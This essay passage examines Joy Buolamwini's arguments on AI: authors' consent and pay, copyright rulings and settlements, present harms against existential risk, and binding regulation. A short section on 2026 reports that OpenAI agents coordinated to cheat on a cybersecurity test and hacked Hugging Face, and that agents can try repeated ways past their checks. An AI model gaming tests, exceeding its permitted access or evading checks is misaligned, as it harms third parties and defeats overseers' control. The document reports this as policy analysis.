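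The Authors Guild (2023) sent the letter in July 2023, before AJL's campaign, to the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft. More than 15,000 writers and supporters signed it. As quoted in The Guardian (2023), the letter demands that companies get permission to use copyrighted work, pay writers fairly for past and continuing use, and pay them fairly when AI output uses their work, even if that output does not infringe copyright.

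One of the letter's three demands is for consent and the other two are for compensation. The letter complains about the lack of credit, in a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Authors Sign Open Letter to Tech CEOs About AI*, but none of the demands is for credit, and none gives writers control beyond the initial permission. AJL therefore asks for more than the letter it promotes. The difference probably reflects the Guild's aims. In *Sign Our Open Letter to Generative AI Leaders*, the Guild told its members that it wanted a licensing system that would keep paying writers whose work companies use.

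Pay was already a grievance among writers. Michigan Public (2023) reported Authors Guild figures showing that full-time writers had a median income of $23,000 in 2022 and that writers' incomes fell 42% between 2009 and 2019. Generative AI did not cause that decline, which came before ChatGPT, but the decline helps explain why so many writers signed.

In June 2025 a group of authors petitioned the largest US publishers to promise never to release books "created by machines", and more than 1,100 people signed the petition within a day, according to OPB's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025).

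### The apprentice gap

Buolamwini also worries about people who have not yet produced any work to protect. She told Syed about taking up the electric guitar again after years away and finding that she still had calluses from her early practice. Junior employees build up judgment in a similar way, through routine work. A young lawyer who summarizes a thousand contracts gets a sense of what a bad one looks like. If AI takes over the summaries, the firm saves money now but may have nobody ready to replace its senior lawyers later. She calls this the "apprentice gap" and asks whether we risk "living in the age of the last masters".

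Individual employers have little reason to prevent it. A firm that trains juniors bears the whole cost, but a competitor can hire them away once they are useful. It can make sense for each firm to cut its entry-level jobs even if the profession as a whole suffers.

Buolamwini offered an analogy but no data, and later research is mixed. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers' employment held up. This fits the first half of her argument, that entry-level jobs disappear. But an earlier study of about 5,000 customer support workers, by Brynjolfsson and others, found that an AI assistant helped novices most and that they kept some of the improvement when the assistant was offline. AI may therefore help junior workers learn on the job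 while reducing how many are hired.

The four Cs would not protect junior copywriters from losing work to automation. A company that had licensed every book in its training data could automate their jobs just as thoroughly, and the licensing payments would go to established writers.

### Fair use and the courts

AI developers reply that they don't need permission. US copyright law allows "fair use" of a work without a license, and courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the original's market. Developers argue that a model learns general patterns of language and does not replace any particular book. OpenAI and Meta have argued that their models' output does not resemble the authors' works, according to The Mary Sue.

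US judges have split on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. The tool was not generative. Ross appealed the ruling. In June Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed the company to scan printed books it bought. But he held that it had no right to download more than seven million pirated copies and keep them in a permanent library.

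Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, mainly because they brought too little evidence that its models hurt their sales. He suggested that authors with better evidence would often win, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Much of Alsup's ruling depended on how the company got its copies, and much of Chhabria's on lost sales. AJL would treat an author's refusal as decisive, but neither judge did.

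The Authors Guild asked the US Copyright Office to require consent and compensation for AI training, but in a May 2025 report the Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now. The Office also concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not.

Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its rival Suno in November. The settlements included licenses for future products, and Warner said its artists would decide whether to allow the use of their voices and likenesses. Rights holders still often sue over alleged piracy. In January 2026, music publishers sued Anthropic for over $3 billion, alleging that it had illegally downloaded more than 20,000 songs.

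### The Anthropic settlement by the four Cs

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay book authors and publishers $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that month. The settlement does best on **compensation**, providing about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books before legal fees, typically split evenly between author and publisher. An author's $1,500 would be a one-time payment equal to about 6.5% of the median income the Guild reported. Some writers thought this far too little. The journalist John Carreyrou and others left the settlement and sued six AI companies that December, noting that the law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement.

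The settlement does almost nothing for consent. Authors could refuse the money, but Anthropic had copied their books long before the settlement. Alsup's ruling still lets the company buy a book, scan it and train on it without asking permission.

The settlement gives authors a little **control**, since Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but Anthropic does not have to retrain or withdraw any model. The settlement covers only past conduct and leaves authors free to sue over the models' output.

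Authors get no **credit** in Claude's answers. They could, however, search a public list of the books the settlement covers, and many learned from it that Anthropic had a copy of their work.

The settlement also illustrates a common objection to licensing, that it favors large rights holders. It covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain deadlines, which big publishers usually handle and self-published authors often skip. Private deals have a similar bias. In 2024 HarperCollins agreed to license some of its nonfiction to an AI company for three years at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. Authors could decline, so the deal did better on consent than Anthropic's settlement, but authors without a large publisher got no such offer. Licensing may favor large developers too, because a startup or a university is less able to pay for millions of books.

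Collective licensing, in which one organization negotiates for many creators, could help smaller authors get paid. Songwriters have long collected money from radio stations this way. But members usually can't approve each use, so writers would gain compensation by giving up some of the control that AJL also demands.

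## Present harms against existential risk

Buolamwini's most direct argument for putting present harms before existential risk is *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from *Unmasking AI* that MIT Technology Review published in October 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

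Buolamwini argues that existing AI systems already injure and kill people without being superintelligent. She considers these harms more dangerous than hypothetical ones because they are real. She says that treating extinction as the bigger problem draws money and lawmakers' attention away from people who need help now. She adds that companies that say they fear their products could end humanity can choose not to release them.

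### How existing systems injure and kill

AI has already hurt people. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators found that Uber's software had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. False face matches can also endanger people. Buolamwini told Syed that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police wrongly arrested her, and that she had contractions in a holding cell. On the WIRED panel in December 2023, Buolamwini said AI was helping to select military targets in attacks that were known to kill civilians.

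It is harder to say how much of each harm AI caused. The Uber car's safety driver was looking at her phone, and Detroit police could have investigated further before arresting Woodruff.

Buolamwini also mentioned a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealthcare, which she said alleged that an algorithm was inaccurate for about 90% of claims. The complaint applies that figure only to appealed denials, alleging that patients win more than 90% of these appeals but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower. The company says it does not use the algorithm to decide coverage.

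### A new meaning for "x-risk"

A patient may die because an insurer stopped paying for care too soon. In 1969 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung called this kind of harm structural violence. It occurs when institutions keep people from meeting basic needs, even if nobody attacks them or intends the harm. The harm counts as violence only if it was avoidable. In Galtung's example, a death from tuberculosis in the 18th century was not violence, because medicine could not have prevented it, but such a death today would be.

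Buolamwini applies the idea to AI, which she says can kill people slowly. She told Syed that she worries about software that denies tenants housing or leaves them in polluted areas with little fresh food. Her excerpt also mentions algorithms that keep patients from getting organ transplants. There is good evidence of similar harm from a simple formula rather than AI. US hospitals long used a kidney test whose formula made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed their placement on transplant lists. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 Black patients had since received credit for lost waiting time, averaging two years each.

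When the WIRED moderator asked about existential risk, Buolamwini said she thinks "more of the excoded", her term for people whom AI harms or could harm. She was treating existential risk as a danger to particular people rather than to the species, which is a fair challenge to the habit of treating only the largest disasters as emergencies.

But her new meaning of "x-risk" also makes risks harder to compare. In the interview with Syed, the excoded include Woodruff, people whose professions AI may replace, and Tom Hanks, whose AI double advertised a dental plan. A government that promised to reduce x-risk in this sense could be trying to prevent anything from wrongful arrests to misleading advertisements.

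Margaret Mitchell, who was also on the panel, tried to connect the two meanings. She argued that if we work backward from a catastrophe, we can see that we are already on the path to it, for instance with drones that decide whom to kill. She proposed basing regulation on rights, including rights to existence and non-discrimination. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes a "decisive" AI catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. If the accumulative kind is possible, AJL's work may also reduce existential risk in the usual sense, though nobody has shown that harms like biased loan decisions could add up to a collapse.

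### Why she wants to ban autonomous weapons

Buolamwini supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making the decision to kill. She endorses the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations. At WIRED she argued that killing becomes easier the further people are from it. She also told Syed that armed robots with facial recognition would be extremely dangerous even if they had no bias.

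Her support for a ban is hard to reconcile with a strict priority for present harms, since a ban would mostly prevent deaths that haven't happened yet. She told Syed that she had seen a video of a four-legged robot with a gun on its back, and that such machines "haunt my sleep". She also opposes airport face scans partly because of what governments might do with them later. So she takes future harms seriously when existing technology and ordinary human decisions would be enough to cause them, but she is skeptical of scenarios that depend on AI becoming superintelligent first.

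### Are real harms more dangerous?

The danger of a harm depends on its size as well as its likelihood, so a certain harm isn't always more dangerous than an uncertain one. Suppose, for illustration, that biased software will definitely kill 10,000 people over the next decade, and that there is also a small chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths from the catastrophe is that chance multiplied by 8 billion.

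| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Compared with 10,000 certain deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 400 million | 40,000 times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 80 times as many |
| 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 | the same |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 8% as many |

If the catastrophe had more than a 1 in 800,000 chance of happening, it would be the larger danger by this measure. Counting future generations who would never be born would lower the threshold further.

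The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was criticizing an editorial in the journal *Nature*, not Buolamwini. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million. But a risk can be too big to ignore without being the top priority. At Price's limit, the catastrophe in the table would still cause fewer expected deaths than the software.

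Defenders of Buolamwini's view can reply that these probabilities are guesses, while Woodruff is a real person. In surveys of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The answer depends largely on the guess, since replacing 5% with 1 in 10 million would cut the expected deaths by a factor of 500,000.

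Price responds that we often have to act on rough expert estimates. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was quite good. But the engineers knew their machine well, whereas AI researchers are guessing about systems that don't exist yet.

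Price also considers the worry that anyone could block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He thinks this worry is reasonable in general but doesn't apply here, because the chances experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

Other things matter besides expected deaths. A court can order a landlord to stop using a biased screening program, but it is less clear what would reduce the chance of extinction, so the same amount of work may do more good on the smaller problem. And someone the police wrongly arrest is owed a remedy even if other people face a greater danger.

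### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

In 2023, many critics shared Buolamwini's worry about distraction. The *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In the *Scientific American* article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna called for regulation based on research into real harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the US, including 1,500 in the UK. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. The headlines were real ones, rewritten by ChatGPT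 in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how serious the impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce worries about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

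The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was not statistically significant. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

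*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Buolamwini's claim was about money and legislation, which the experiments did not measure. People can worry about both present harms and existential risk, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. In *Unmasking AI*, a review of Buolamwini's book of the same name, Nguyen reports that she criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, for putting long-term existential risks ahead of immediate harms. The movement has directed a lot of money to research on AI risk, but some of it might never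 have gone to AJL's causes anyway, so the total doesn't show how much they lost. Nguyen, who has experience in both AI safety and tech ethics, thinks the two are compatible.

Warnings about extinction may even have helped the League, because they probably pushed AI up governments' lists of priorities. Buolamwini told Syed that people's eyes used to glaze over when she mentioned AI bias, and that she was encouraged to see AI near the top of those lists. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests and directed federal agencies to address algorithmic discrimination.

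### Why don't worried companies hold back?

AI companies can delay a release they think is dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because of concerns about misuse. Companies often argue that a less careful competitor would release something similar anyway. This is a convenient excuse, but it may be true. If it is, the solution is a law that binds every company, which Buolamwini also wants.

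Her argument is better evidence about the companies than about the danger. A company might release a risky product because it doesn't believe its own warnings, or because it believes them and wants the money. Some of the scientists worried about extinction, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley, are academics.

### What changed in 2026

In August 2026 the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated for days to cheat on a cybersecurity test during the incident in which they hacked Hugging Face (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This incident is a present harm because it has already happened and had a victim. It is also relevant to the fear that people could lose control of AI, which researchers think is one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The incident makes loss of control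 harder to dismiss as purely hypothetical, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

Neither AJL nor Buolamwini seems to have commented publicly on the agent incidents. PRINT Magazine's July 2026 page for the podcast *Design Matters* is about her career, her book and *Coded Bias*, and the episode is apparently a rerun.

Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini's coauthor on *Gender Shades*, has been more outspoken, though she was not speaking for AJL. In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted in September, she compared talk of models going "rogue" to asking whether a bridge decided to collapse. She would rather ask who built such a flimsy bridge. Gebru is right that the builder is responsible. But AI agents, unlike bridges, can try one way after another to get past the checks on them, so preventing the next incident also requires understanding how they do this.

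In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown. She said AI executives market their systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

Others also contrasted present and future dangers that September. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that debating whether AI will destroy or save us means ignoring data centers and AI weapons. In *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day*, Mollenkamp and Amistoso (2026) reported on the environmental threat that data centers pose to Black and Brown communities. They cited a poll in which about 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental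 impact, despite the warnings about extinction.

### Altman and the case for binding law

Buolamwini told Syed that "we ultimately need legislation that goes beyond voluntary company commitments". She welcomed Biden's executive order but noted that it mostly affected federal agencies and areas with federal funding. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Trump and leading technology executives signed voluntary safety standards on September 29, 2026. AI companies were therefore still making the kind of promise that Buolamwini considers insufficient.

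Joy Buolamwini discussed regulation with Sam Altman on November 7, 2023, at an event in San Francisco moderated by Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal, according to the Commonwealth Club's *Joy Buolamwini and Sam Altman* (2023). Both wanted the government to regulate AI, and both worried about its effect on the 2024 election. Altman said that OpenAI had called for regulation "first and loudest", according to The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI* (2023). Buolamwini said that governments needed to step in because they should act in the public interest. She also thought companies would be more careful if they faced consequences for mistakes, such as a system mistranslating a post about someone's faith and labeling the person a terrorist.

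A month later, at the WIRED event, Buolamwini said Altman's answers had not surprised her. He reminded her of many people in technology who have a "privileged optimism" about AI. She had wanted more specifics and thought she got them in some areas, including the future of work. She was glad companies were no longer resisting regulation outright, but she warned of "corporate capture" and said self-regulation had already failed with social media.

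She had reason to be cautious. When Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, he proposed licensing powerful models, which would do nothing about a simple tenant-screening program. That June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous".

The size of penalties also matters. Mitchell pointed out at WIRED that a company that budgets $4 million for a fine and pays only $2 million will feel it has gained $2 million.

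### Redress and refusal

Buolamwini told Syed that most conversations about AI governance leave out redress for people AI has already harmed. A right to appeal isn't enough. The complaint against UnitedHealthcare alleges that appeals usually succeed but that hardly anyone makes one. A better system would tell people when software had influenced a decision and let them quickly reach someone who could reverse it.

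Redress can also take years. Robert Williams received $300,000 from Detroit in 2024, more than four years after his wrongful arrest. And no one could compensate the victims of an extinction, so people who worry about existential risk have good reason to focus on prevention.

Buolamwini also wants people to have a right to refuse AI systems, such as airport face scans. The TSA describes the scans as optional, but some travelers told AJL they did not know they could refuse.

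But people can't always avoid AI by refusing to use it themselves. Buolamwini told the House science committee in 2019 that a person may still have a neighbor with a facial recognition camera, or apply for a job without knowing that software screens the applications. People may do better by refusing together. Tenants in Brooklyn, with Buolamwini's support, organized against their landlord's plan to install facial recognition, and the landlord dropped the plan in 2019.

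### Can a deployed system be stopped?

Facebook set a precedent for recalling a widely used AI system, as carmakers recall defective cars. In November 2021 it said it would shut down the feature that recognized people in photos and delete more than a billion faceprints, the sets of numbers it used to identify faces.

Nguyen writes that an Illinois biometric data law forced Facebook to delete the biometric data it held. The law probably contributed to the deletion, since Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action brought under it. But Facebook presented the deletion as its own decision and cited public concerns and unclear regulation.

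The deletion also didn't end Meta's use of facial recognition. The company kept the underlying software and in 2024 began testing facial recognition again to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces. This might help someone like Hanks, but it revives a technology that Buolamwini has spent years opposing.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete data and the facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI restored it there about four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

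Both companies controlled the systems, so they could delete them or switch them off. Stability AI could stop offering Stable Diffusion, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.
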